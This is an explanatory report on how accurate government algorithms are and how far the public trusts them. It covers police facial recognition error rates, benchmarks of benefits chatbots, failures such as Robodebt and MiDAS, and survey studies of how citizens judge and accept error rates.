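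The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes that test. Researchers reused photographs of 401 volunteers, collected in 2022 to test different software, and put reference pictures of them among about 180,000 custody photographs. They then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the collection, and the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510.

The researchers obtained that result without a threshold, which would have removed candidates whose similarity score was too low. The software therefore returned the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. With this setting, even a search for someone who isn't in the collection returns a list of people, all of them wrong. At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false candidates in searches for absent people, but it found the right person in only 91.9% of searches for people who were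 present.

The laboratory also tried a threshold of 0.8. Searches for White people who were not in the database then returned a false candidate 0.04% of the time, compared with 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. A single average would hide these differences. The errors harm people whose custody photographs are in the database, because the police may investigate them as false candidates.

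The police have not disclosed the threshold they use, so it is unclear which of these results describes real searches. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the change after forces complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Many of the lost matches may have been false, since even a threshold of 0.9 lost only about 8% of true matches in the laboratory. But the laboratory test used mostly sharp, well-posed photographs of volunteers, while investigators often have a blurred frame from a security camera, so the police may have lost many real leads too.

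The false match rates could also be higher in practice, because the national database is about a hundred times larger than the test collection and so is more likely to contain a lookalike. The Home Office replies that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every candidate, but the laboratory did not test that step. Policing Insight, a publication for police professionals, cites error rates of up to 32.5% and 34% from two standard tests in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Trained operators may do better, but false candidates are hard to rule out because the software picks faces that resemble the suspect's.

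In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said that the data-protection regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Until then, the regulator had known no more than the public, and people had trusted or distrusted the system without knowing its error rates.

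### Scanning a crowd

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers on the spot. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives the force's count as 2,077 alerts, ten of them false, and 962 arrests. The force advertises a false alert rate of 0.0003%.

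That percentage is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces. A passer-by can use it to judge how likely she is to be stopped by mistake. An officer who has just received an alert needs the share of alerts that are false, which is ten in 2,077, or about 0.5%. By either measure, this system makes few false identifications. A correct alert doesn't always justify an arrest, and fewer than half of them led to one. Some were for people officers only wanted to check, such as registered sex offenders under court-imposed conditions.

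The difference between the percentage of faces that trigger a false alert and the percentage of alerts that are false matters more when few wanted people walk past. At some of London's busiest stations, the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and received a single alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The Metropolitan Police's rate of false alerts per face is almost exactly the same, but 99.5% of its alerts were right. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, calls the British Transport Police figures laughable. They could mean that hardly anyone on the watchlist used those stations, or that the cameras failed to recognise the people who did.

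Counts of alerts can't show how often the cameras miss wanted people, because a missed person triggers no alert. To measure misses, testers have to send people they know past the cameras. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* describes an earlier official test in which volunteers on a watchlist passed the cameras about 4,000 times. The testers found no false matches at the setting the Metropolitan Police uses. According to the article, the force takes this as evidence that the system is fair, but the criminologist Pete Fussey argues that the test did not properly assess false matches at that setting. He has a point, because a test that produces no false matches can't show which group would suffer most from them later.

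The later record raises some concern because eight of the ten people in the false alerts were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force says that the sample is very small and the imbalance is not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the racial make-up of the crowd that passed the cameras. If half the crowd was Black, at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5% of the time. If 40% was Black, the chance falls to about 1%. Nobody else can check the force's claim unless it publishes an estimate of the crowd's make-up.

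### Answering questions about benefits

Chatbots are harder to score than face matches, and the results vary a lot with the test. Nava, an American company, built one to help caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles advise people on benefits. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested it with multiple-choice questions about food stamps (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP). They based the questions on mistakes that state agencies commonly make, and two experts verified each answer. The chatbot answered 85% of the questions correctly. It scored between 76% and 82% on the sets of 45 questions that the researchers gave to caseworkers.

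Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on 459 scenarios about food stamps. Models reply in their own words, as they would to a real client, instead of choosing from four answers. Experts have validated what a good reply should contain. The best score in the original study, published in June 2026, was 68.1%. In October, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.9%. A reply can lose marks for omitting something as well as for a false statement, so these scores aren't simply the chance of getting a true answer.

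They are also scores for models that could search the web and ask the client questions. In the original study, models averaged 28.2% with neither ability, 32.7% with web search alone, 52.7% with follow-up questions alone and 58.4% with both. Follow-up questions probably help so much because eligibility depends on where people live, whom they live with and what they earn, and few clients know which of these to mention. A government chatbot that answers a single typed question may therefore be much less reliable than the same model in a conversation.

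Vals AI found that models did badly when the answer depended on local office procedures, which agencies often don't publish, or on recent changes in the law. The average score was about 60% on questions about using benefits and 41% on questions about overpayments and fraud, although there were only six questions in the second group. Claimants probably need a correct answer more when they are accused of fraud than when their card doesn't work.

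### How often officials are wrong

The caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' control group, who had no chatbot, answered 49% of the questions correctly, compared with the 20% to 25% that guessing would have produced. They had about four years' experience on average, but they advise clients on a dozen or more programs, the questions were meant to be hard, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. The result therefore doesn't show that half of what caseworkers tell clients is wrong. Still, a chatbot that gets 15% of the same questions wrong makes far fewer errors than these caseworkers did.

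Officials' decisions have high error rates too. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 44% of food stamp denials are incorrect and that the federal workers' compensation system has an error rate of 20% to 40%. Federal reviewers of food stamp cases count procedural faults, such as a defective notice, as well as wrong outcomes, so the share of denied households that were entitled to benefits is probably below 44%. Because the 44% figure covers only denials, we should compare it with the share of an algorithm's denials that are wrong. Comparing it with an algorithm's overall error rate would make the officials look worse than they are.

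Whether a tool appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. Magesh and colleagues built a tool that drafts follow-up questions for officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The questions were much better than those in the state's historical records, and the officials liked the tool. An agency could easily have bought it on that evidence. But the researchers also ran a randomised trial, in which officials without the tool did just as well and worked just as fast on the same kind of cases. The old records came from officials with heavy caseloads, while those in the trial had time to concentrate, and this difference seems to explain much of the tool's apparent advantage over the records.

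So a claim that a system is "better than humans" needs a description of those humans, including their workload. The right comparison is a tired official with 60 files on her desk if the agency would otherwise leave her workload unchanged, but an official with time to read the files if the agency could spend the same money on more staff.

### Four failures and their causes

The best-known failures of government algorithms did far more damage than you would expect from an ordinary error rate. These failures had different causes, and only some involved a system that had learned from data.

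In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, according to the OECD. From 2013 it used a machine-learning risk model to choose which applications officials should examine, and the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials received the high-risk files with no explanation of the scores. But the model was only one route to an accusation. Investigators also treated all parents who used a suspect childcare agency as suspects, and the authority demanded a whole year's benefit back for small mistakes such as a missing signature. A more accurate model would have sent fewer innocent families into this process, but the process would still have ruined many of the families who went through it. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

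Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule rather than machine learning. From 2015 to 2019 it compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits, correctly reporting no income. The scheme would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she was unemployed, and the agency would bill her for a debt unless she could prove otherwise. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

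The software did this arithmetic correctly. The mistake was in the rule, so testing the software against its specification would have found no errors. Staff had previously asked employers for details when they found such mismatches, but under the scheme the person who received the letter had to supply the evidence. Lawyers in the responsible department had warned in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful without new legislation.

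Michigan introduced its unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, in 2013. Magesh and colleagues report that it led to false accusations against more than 20,000 claimants, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. They call it a model, but it mainly applied rules to find discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records. It sent the claimant an online questionnaire and could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud, even if the claimant had long stopped checking the account. The state later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong.

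About 7% of those findings were right, compared with 16% of the flags in the fraud example. A discrepancy that indicates fraud 7% of the time may be a good reason to call someone. Michigan used it to impose penalties, so its decision to act without an investigation did as much harm as the rules.

New York City's chatbot for business owners, launched in October 2023, is the only one of the four built on a language model. In March 2024, journalists at The Markup found that it told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and told landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are illegal there. The city chose to put the chatbot on an official website, where people had good reason to expect correct legal information. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these findings because the journalists picked questions likely to expose mistakes. The city could have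 measured one before the launch by asking its lawyers to check a few hundred typical answers.

None of these disasters would have shown up in a model's AUC. In three of them, officials imposed debts or penalties on weak evidence, and the people affected found it very hard to object. How far to trust a benefits system therefore depends on what the agency does with a flag as well as how often the flag is right.

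### What agencies publish and what they leave out

Public registers of government algorithms mostly explain what a system is for and who runs it. The Canadian register, as described earlier, tells affected people little about how decisions are made. Britain's template has a heading for model performance, but a department can fill it in without stating an error rate. Separate test reports aren't always more informative. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software that will replace the police's current tool for searching the national database reports "high search accuracy" at settings with no significant demographic variation. It gives no figures and refers readers to the laboratory's full report.

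The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the watchlist size, threshold, estimated number of faces, true and false alerts, and arrests for each deployment of live facial recognition. Readers can therefore calculate false alerts as a share of either faces or alerts. In Croydon on 9 January, for example, one of nine alerts was false. The force reports a false alert rate of 0.01% because it divides by the estimated 7,720 faces, but 11% of the alerts were false.

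Publishing the counts also lets readers catch mistakes that an annual percentage alone would hide. In Uxbridge on 1 October, the system produced one false alert among 12,308 faces, or 0.008%, but the force printed 0.00008%, a hundred times too low. For King's Cross on 16 May, the force listed three alerts and three arrests but classified none of the alerts as true or false. These mistakes hardly change the overall picture.

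The record still omits the people whom the cameras missed, and it doesn't break the alerts down by race or sex. A citizen can use it to judge whether the system often stops the wrong person, but not whether the system finds most of the people it is meant to find, or whether she is more likely than her neighbour to trigger a false alert.

For a system that flags people, outsiders could work out most of what they need from four counts: correct flags, false flags, people correctly not flagged and people missed. The 90%, the 16% and the 10% in the fraud example come from these counts. The agency would have to estimate the last two from a random sample of unflagged cases, and it should say how large the sample was. It should also give the counts separately for groups that may have different error rates, and publish them again whenever it changes the software or the threshold. For a chatbot, the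 agency should instead publish a sample of real questions, the share of answers experts judged wrong, and the subjects on which the chatbot did worst.

To judge officials' trust as well, outsiders need to know what officials did with the system's output. If the agency reported how many correct and false flags its caseworkers upheld, anyone could see whether the caseworkers were telling the two apart. Agencies already hold much of this information in their case files, at least for the flags they investigate. Agencies would also need to publish the error rate of officials working without the system on similar cases with a similar workload, because a claimant who asks for a human decision should know how often human decisions are wrong.

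## What opinion surveys show about trust in government AI

Agencies publish few error rates, so most people must have formed their views of government AI without seeing one. The widest survey of those views is by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. It questioned people in 33 member countries, mainly between September and November 2025, and published the results in June 2026.

### Six expectations

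In the survey for the OECD's chapter *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), respondents thought about how agencies could use AI in the future, then rated their confidence in six outcomes from 0 to 10. The OECD counts a rating of 6 or more as confidence.

| Outcome | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services suit individual needs better | 43% |
| Costs fall | 42% |
| Humans oversee critical decisions and have the final say | 37% |
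| Treatment is fair and unbiased | 35% |
| Agencies are open about how and where they use AI | 34% |
| Personal information stays safe | 32% |

People expect government AI to be useful more often than they expect it to be fair or careful with their data, but none of the six outcomes is expected by a majority. Of the respondents, 35% were confident in none of the outcomes, 25% in one or two, 19% in three or four, and 22% in five or six. On average, respondents were confident in about 2.2 outcomes, based on the sum of the shares in the table.

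The OECD calls the 35% "very skeptical", which is probably too strong, because the group includes anyone who answered 5, the midpoint of the scale, to every question. On each question, about a quarter of respondents either chose 5 or said they didn't know. If these were the same people every time, only about a tenth of all respondents would have been confident in nothing and also given at least one low rating. The true share is between a tenth and 35%, so many of the 35% may have no opinion yet.

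The share of people confident in none of the outcomes rises from 24% among those under 30 to 41% among those aged 50 and over, and is also higher among people with less education. People who say they could explain AI to others are confident in 0.74 more outcomes, on average, than similar people who don't know what AI is. But these people, like the weekly chatbot users in Gilbert and Zandermann's survey, may know nothing about the systems their government runs.

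### Trust in government and optimism about its AI

People who trust their government tend to expect more from its AI. The OECD used a regression to estimate how the number of outcomes a person is confident in changes with one characteristic while the others stay the same. The largest difference was linked to views on regulation. People who think their government would regulate new technologies appropriately are confident in 0.75 more outcomes than those who think it wouldn't, which is a lot when the average is 2.2.

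This finding is weaker evidence for regulation than it looks. The regulation question is about what the government would do with a new technology, and its example is AI, so it nearly repeats the question it is supposed to explain. Anyone who expects the government to handle AI well will answer both positively. A survey taken at one time also can't show that better regulation would change anyone's mind, although the OECD describes confidence in regulation as having the greatest "effect" on attitudes.

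People who expect their country to reduce greenhouse gas emissions are confident in 0.39 more AI outcomes than people who do not. The difference is only 0.25 for people who think agencies would use their personal data solely for legitimate purposes. Opinions about the climate therefore predict opinions about AI better than opinions about data handling do, even though data handling is far more relevant to AI systems. The OECD suggests that people may be judging in general whether their government can deal with difficult problems. This fits the finding by Wenzelburger and colleagues in Germany that support for an algorithm depends heavily on trust in the institutions behind it.

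The pattern does not hold between countries. According to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), Norway and Iceland are among only eight member countries where a majority trusts the national government. Yet more than 40% of people in each country are confident in none of the six outcomes. People in Ireland are equally doubtful about government AI, although Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions* lists Ireland among the countries where at least 60% trust the public service. In Korea and Switzerland, people trust the government and are also unusually positive about its AI.

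These findings are compatible. Suppose 60% of people in one country trust the government, and 30% of them are optimistic about its AI, compared with 10% of everyone else. Overall, 22% are optimistic. In another country, only 30% trust the government, but 50% of them and 30% of everyone else are optimistic, or 36% overall. In both countries, the share of optimists is 20 points higher among people who trust the government, but it is higher overall in the country with less trust.

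Something other than trust in government must therefore affect how optimistic a country is. The OECD mentions experience of digital services and cultural attitudes to technology. The reliability of each government's systems could also matter, but nobody has comparable error rates for 33 countries.

Part of the difference may come from how the surveys were done. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 28 of the 33 countries online. Statistical offices, a university or another firm ran the survey in the other five, which were Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Mexico and Norway. Three of those five are among the countries most doubtful about government AI, compared with four of the 28 Ipsos surveyed. This could be chance with so few countries, but people who join online panels may well be more comfortable with technology than the people a statistical office reaches.

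### Asking about AI in general and about particular uses

British surveys show how much the answers depend on what people are asked to judge. Nesta, a research and innovation foundation, commissioned a poll of 2,050 UK adults in November 2025. The poll found that 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. It also found that 41% considered AI dangerous and thought the public sector should not use it, while 29% wanted it widely adopted. Only 28% supported AI in policing.

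A year earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute had asked 3,513 UK adults about eight specific uses of AI. In their report, *How do people feel about AI?*, 91% saw police facial recognition as beneficial. The two surveys named different uses and also measured different attitudes, since a person can see some benefit in a technology without supporting it. Still, the 63-point gap suggests that people asked about "AI in policing" aren't thinking mainly of the facial recognition that police already use.

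The word "AI" may itself put people off. In a 2025/26 survey by Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), 72% of adults were comfortable with the government using data to find patterns and trends, which is a fair description of what a fraud detector does. Nesta's wording also varies. Peach's *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision* describes the same 41% as regarding public-sector AI as "dangerous or unproven". It matters which of these people meant, because a good test result might reassure someone who thinks a system is unproven but might not reassure someone who thinks it is dangerous.

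The Ada Lovelace Institute's questions are more useful for judging whether trust matches reliability, because they let us compare one use with another. Here are its results for the three uses closest to public services:

| Use | Had heard of it | See it as beneficial | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 90% | 91% | 39% |
| Assessing cancer risk from a scan | not given here | 86% | not given here |
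| Assessing eligibility for benefits | 18% | 47% | 59% |

People are far more positive about face recognition than about benefits AI, which is consistent with how the systems are known to have performed. British police software did well in most of the tests described earlier, while several of the worst failures of government algorithms involved benefits. But knowledge of those failures can't explain much of the difference in attitudes. Only 18% of people had heard of AI assessing benefit claims, so at least two-thirds of those who were concerned about it hadn't known of it before the survey. Many people may simply prefer a system that looks for criminals to one that checks claimants.

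Concern about the use of AI in benefits systems rose from 44% in the previous survey, two years earlier. But concern rose for every use of AI that both surveys asked about, so the increase doesn't show that people had learned something about benefits systems in particular. The Ada Lovelace Institute also warns that the two samples differ.

Concern about police facial recognition also partly matches the technology's error rates across ethnic groups. It worried 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people, compared with 39% of the public as a whole. A year later, the National Physical Laboratory published false match rates that followed a similar order at one setting. Respondents couldn't have seen those figures, but they may have heard about similar problems elsewhere or judged the police by how officers had treated them. With only three groups, the order could also match by chance.

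The survey also measured preferences for explanations and for ways to appeal, both of which Parker described. Just 8% thought it more important for an automated decision to be accurate than for someone to explain it. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulation and 65% chose a way to appeal against decisions. Low trust in a survey may therefore reflect the lack of a right to appeal.

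### A federal chatbot in the United States

The United States did not take part in the OECD survey, but pollsters can now ask Americans about a specific system, the chatbot their government launched on America.gov on 29 September 2026 to help people find federal information. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot at first contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including that he won the 2020 election, and then stopped answering certain political questions.

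YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026), dated 5 October, concerns a chatbot run by the federal government that answers questions about government services. The question is much more specific than one about "AI in the public sector" because it gives both the operator and the task, but it doesn't mention America.gov or how often any chatbot is wrong. Less than a week after the launch, few people could have used the new chatbot enough to judge it. Others may have judged it only by the row about the election, which is little evidence of whether the chatbot gets the rules for food stamps right.

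Public opinion of the operator can also change quickly for political reasons. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre, found that 44% of Americans had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, that share rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats.

The agencies' information can't have become both more and less reliable overall, so at most one party's supporters changed their trust in the right direction, unless the two groups had different information in mind. If people judge a federal chatbot in the same way, their trust in it could change after an election even if its answers stayed the same.

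### Why these answers can't show a mismatch

None of these surveys measures both trust and reliability for the same system. The OECD's question is especially hard to compare with reliability because it concerns future uses of AI, which have no track record. Its six outcomes also don't include the system giving correct answers. Fair treatment comes closest, but a system could treat every group equally and still be wrong about a third of the people in each.

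The OECD's question also covers all government AI systems at once. Suppose a country's benefits agency has an excellent fraud detector and its employment service has a poor one. If 35% of people are confident that government AI will be fair, that share may be too low for the first system and too high for the second. Averaging the two error rates wouldn't help, because nobody knows which system, if any, respondents had in mind.

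The surveys are better evidence about politics than about whether the public is mistaken. A minister who wants to introduce an AI system can learn from them that voters worry about data protection and that older people will be harder to persuade. People's doubts can stop a system from being adopted whether or not those doubts are well founded.

Agencies can collect the missing measurements of accuracy and user trust together. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), from Britain's Government Digital Service, describes two public pilots of an AI assistant in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. The team measured accuracy and user trust. If an agency also recorded which users received wrong answers, it could check whether those users trusted the assistant less. It could then see whether trust fell after an update made the assistant worse. No national survey of attitudes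 to AI could detect such a change.

### Australia after Robodebt

*New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust* (Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2026) reports that 51% of people in Australia had high or moderately high trust in 2025, up from 38% in 2021. Australians were also more confident than the OECD average about all six AI outcomes. If citizens' trust followed the record of government systems, it would probably be low in Australia because of Robodebt, the government's unlawful debt-collection scheme.

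"Highest ever" means the highest of only three surveys, which the OECD began in 2021. The government also describes the 51% as trust in "public institutions", although the 40% average it compares this with is the OECD's figure for trust in national governments. The rise is still large. By comparison, average trust in the countries that took part all three times was almost the same in 2025 as in 2021.

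The government says it earned the trust. Patrick Gorman, the assistant minister, credits shorter waits for services and efforts to improve the public service's capability and integrity. CoinGeek's *Digitalization, AI drive trust in public service in Australia* adds that agencies have published statements explaining how they use AI. Some of the OECD's results fit this account. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Australians who expected the government to regulate new technologies appropriately rose by at least five points, as did the share who expected it to use their data only for legitimate purposes. But these results are also opinions, and they don't show that the welfare agency now sends fewer wrong debt notices.

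Perhaps people remember Robodebt but don't think of it as AI. The scheme used a fixed rule, whereas the OECD's explanation of AI to respondents gave Siri, Alexa and personalised online recommendations as everyday examples, which may not have brought debt notices to mind. It is less plausible that people have forgotten Robodebt. It ended six years before the latest survey, but forgetting can't easily explain the earlier part of the rise, because a royal commission was investigating the scheme in 2022 and 2023 and the news covered it heavily.

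The AI questions may also measure trust in general. The OECD's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions in Australia* found that trust in the federal government rose in every population group between 2021 and 2023. The change of government in 2022 may have contributed to the rise, though trust usually increases mainly among the winning party's supporters. The AICD's *Australia defies global trust trends* (2026) reports that an index of Australians' trust in key institutions rose from 49 to 54 in a year, even as unease about AI grew. We would expect this if people answered the OECD's questions by thinking mainly about the government, not AI.

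General trust in government probably explains much of the Australian result, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people in Norway and Iceland also trust their governments and are still doubtful about government AI.

The OECD could test this with data it already has. Its regression includes a term for each country, which measures how optimistic people there are after allowing for their trust in government and other characteristics. If Australia's term is close to the average, these factors account for its lead, but if it is well above the average, something else must be raising Australians' confidence.

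An experiment could test whether people have forgotten Robodebt or failed to connect it with AI. Researchers would give a random half of respondents a short, neutral account of the scheme before asking the six questions. If that half were less confident than the others, people hadn't been taking Robodebt into account. Asking everyone beforehand which government systems they think of as AI would help show why. If both halves were equally confident, people might have considered the scheme already, or their general trust might be too strong for one example to matter.

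To test whether reform earned the trust, researchers would need to know what share of debt notices were wrong before and after the reforms, based on an independent check of a random sample. They would also need to ask people about the welfare agency separately from the rest of the government. If better performance raised trust, it should have risen most among people who deal with that agency often, including those who once received a Robodebt notice. The OECD first asked its AI questions in 2025, so the answers can't show whether Australians' confidence in government AI has recovered since Robodebt or never fell.

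## Whether citizens know the error rates and respond to them

The opinion surveys asked people how they feel about government AI, but not how often they think it is wrong. Rebitschek and colleagues did ask this in a survey of 3,086 people in Germany. They chose two algorithms with published accuracy figures, COMPAS and the Schufa credit score, so they could compare people's guesses with those figures.

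### What Germans guessed

Interviewers read the questions aloud after explaining the two kinds of error with an example about security scanners. For Schufa, they asked people to imagine 100 insolvent people and estimate how many Schufa would mistakenly rate as solvent. They also asked about the opposite mistake. For COMPAS, they asked about 100 offenders who were at risk of reoffending and 100 who weren't. Half the sample answered these questions about COMPAS, and the other half answered them about human experts.

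Each pair of answers implies an AUC. If someone thinks COMPAS misses 30 in 100 people who reoffend and wrongly flags 20 in 100 who don't, the average error rate is 25% and the implied AUC is 0.75.

| | COMPAS | Schufa |
|---|---|---|
| Published AUC | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Average AUC implied by the guesses | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Guessed too high | 61% | 45.5% |
| Within about 0.05 | 14% | 21.5% |
| Guessed too low | 25% | 33% |

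On average, people correctly rated Schufa as more accurate than COMPAS, and their average estimate for Schufa was almost exactly right. But only about one in five people came within 0.05 of the true figure for Schufa. The average was accurate because high and low guesses cancelled out.

Even the correct ranking may be weak evidence that people know the error rates. The two tools' AUCs differ by 0.13, but people's average guesses differed by only 0.05, which Lee and See would call poor resolution. People also gave similar answers about algorithms that select job applicants or assess whether someone lives healthily, and across all four uses they thought about one in four decisions was wrong. Someone who answered "25" to every question would give every algorithm an AUC of 0.75, which is too high for COMPAS and too low for Schufa. Rebitschek and colleagues accept that people may have a general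 idea of how good algorithms are and apply it to all of them.

People who overestimated the tools were more likely to have a college degree, while those who underestimated them tended to have less education, lower incomes and more experience of unemployment. The researchers suggest that educated people may see more exaggerated stories about AI. If so, the greater confidence in government AI that the OECD found among educated people may not come from knowing more about its reliability.

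The benchmarks have weaknesses. Schufa, a private company, reports its own accuracy, and few Germans have reason to know how well an American court's software works. Respondents were also guessing about a tool that gives a yes or no, while the published AUCs use every level of the score. Reducing a score to yes or no usually lowers its AUC, so people probably overestimated both tools by more than the table suggests. The survey didn't cover a benefits or policing system that respondents might deal with themselves.

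### How many errors people accept

After each guess, the interviewers asked people how many errors they would accept at most. People typically accepted 5 to 7 in 100 but expected 20 to 30. The gap ranged from 14 percentage points for credit scoring to 21 for missed reoffenders.

Rebitschek and colleagues' survey does not fully support their conclusion that the public will accept algorithms only if they meet strict accuracy requirements. An error rate of 6% implies an AUC of 0.94, which neither tool comes close to. But people also accepted few errors from human experts, whom they expected to be wrong about as often as algorithms. Respondents over 29 tolerated only one or two more errors per 100 from experts than from algorithms, and younger people tolerated about four more from algorithms. Anyone who insisted on 6% would have to reject the judge as well as the software, yet somebody has to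 decide whether to release an offender. The answers seem to describe what people would like rather than what they require, since people who expected more errors also tended to accept more, which would be surprising if they had a fixed standard in mind.

They may also not have realised what they were accepting. About 21 in 1,000 people in Germany default on a debt in a given year. At the average error rates that people accepted, a credit score would catch 20 of these 21 but would also wrongly flag 58 of the other 979, or about six in 100. That sounds strict, but 58 of the 78 flags, or 74%, would be wrong. This is the same effect as in the fraud example.

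The researchers report that people require an average of 63% of flags to be right, rather than 26%. They calculated the share for each respondent before averaging, and anyone who accepts no false alarms requires 100%, which raises the average. For reoffending, which is far more common than default, their figure is 91%. By the rough estimate given earlier, about 48% of the people COMPAS labels high risk go on to reoffend.

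People also cared about which kind of error a tool makes. They found it less acceptable to miss a future reoffender than to flag someone harmless. In credit scoring, they likewise found it less acceptable to miss a future defaulter than to flag someone who would repay. The credit scoring result is odd because about 98% of people in Germany don't default, so the only error that can harm them is a false alarm. They may have assumed that false alarms would happen to other people.

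### One figure or two

In their survey of Germans, Wenzelburger and colleagues tested whether people respond to being told how well an algorithm performs. They showed some respondents, chosen at random, algorithms that had predicted 5%, 10% or 15% of burglaries or skin cancers, and showed the others algorithms that had predicted 85%, 90% or 95%. They then measured support for using such algorithms on a scale from 0 to 1.

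Average support for the policing algorithm was 0.60 among people who saw poor performance and 0.63 among those who saw good performance. For skin cancer, the averages were 0.64 and 0.66. Allowing for sampling error, the true effect in policing could be between roughly zero and 0.06, and even 0.06 is small for an 80-percentage-point improvement in performance.

By comparison, support was 0.11 to 0.17 higher among people with complete trust in the relevant institutions than among otherwise similar people with none. But the researchers couldn't assign trust at random, and people who trust institutions may differ in other ways that make them like algorithms, so only the small effect of performance is clearly causal.

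The study's design probably reduced that effect. The researchers asked about support for such algorithms in general, so a respondent could think the examples were useless and still want the police to use better ones. Many respondents also spent too little time on the introduction to take it in. The share of burglaries predicted is also a poor measure of quality, since software that marked every street as high risk would predict all of them.

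British respondents reacted much more strongly when they could compare two systems. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked 2,143 people to choose between pairs of systems for processing visa applications and parking permits. A table listed each system's features, including its accuracy, its cost and whether applicants could appeal. The researchers set each feature at random to estimate how much it changed the share of people choosing a system. The parking task had two versions, one in which officials had little discretion and one in which they had a lot.

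| Change in the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate instead of 80% | +8 points | +7 | +4 |
| 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Costs £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |

If each level of accuracy appeared equally often, people chose a visa system about 59% of the time when it was 99% accurate and about 41% of the time when it was 80% accurate. Accuracy was one of the most influential features, though not an overriding one. Cutting a visa system's error rate from 20% to 10% raised support by about as much as removing the right of appeal lowered it. Giving officials a larger role in the decision did little to make up for an inaccurate algorithm.

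The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The German participants had nothing to compare a figure such as 90% with, but anyone can see that 99% is better than 80%. A table with six rows also makes accuracy hard to overlook. Horvath and colleagues acknowledge that citizens may never see such complete information in real life, and the German experiment is probably closer to how most people encounter these systems.

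The British respondents also had to choose one system from each pair. Someone who wanted no algorithm would still probably pick the more accurate one, so a preference for accuracy doesn't necessarily mean accuracy makes people trust a system. Respondents rated each system's fairness separately, so they could give both low ratings. Better accuracy raised these ratings too, but by less.

How much weight people give accuracy may also depend on how it is described. *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) notes that similar studies of medical AI differ on how much accuracy matters to people. In one, it mattered most. In another, people cared more about explanations and a doctor's involvement, but that study described accuracy only in phrases such as "somewhat better" than a physician. People may have given accuracy little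 weight because they couldn't tell how large the improvement was.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons designed a study to find out which errors people most want to avoid. He planned to tell about 2,200 British adults that, of every 100 children referred to social workers, the workers wrongly close the cases of ten who are at risk and needlessly investigate ten who are safe. Respondents would choose between programs that reduce each number by zero to ten. If preventing one missed case changed their choices as much as preventing three needless investigations, he could infer that they would accept three more needless investigations to prevent one more missed case.

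This exchange rate would be more useful to a council than a preference for "accuracy", because a council that lowers its threshold for investigation will miss fewer children at risk but investigate more safe families. The rate isn't obvious in advance. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites research on criminal trials in which people preferred letting a guilty person go to convicting an innocent one, but the Germans in Rebitschek and colleagues' survey tended to prefer wrongly flagging someone as a likely reoffender to missing someone who would reoffend. The registry entry for his study, *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* (2025), was last updated in July 2025 and contains no results.

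### The same decision from a person

Citizens' judgments of a decision depend partly on whether an algorithm or an official made it, and not only on its errors. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports an American survey experiment that described decisions about employment and unemployment that were identical except for who had made them. Respondents judged the algorithms more harshly and were more likely to see them as unfair, opaque and prone to error. Since the decisions were otherwise the same, respondents must have already had a low opinion of algorithms.

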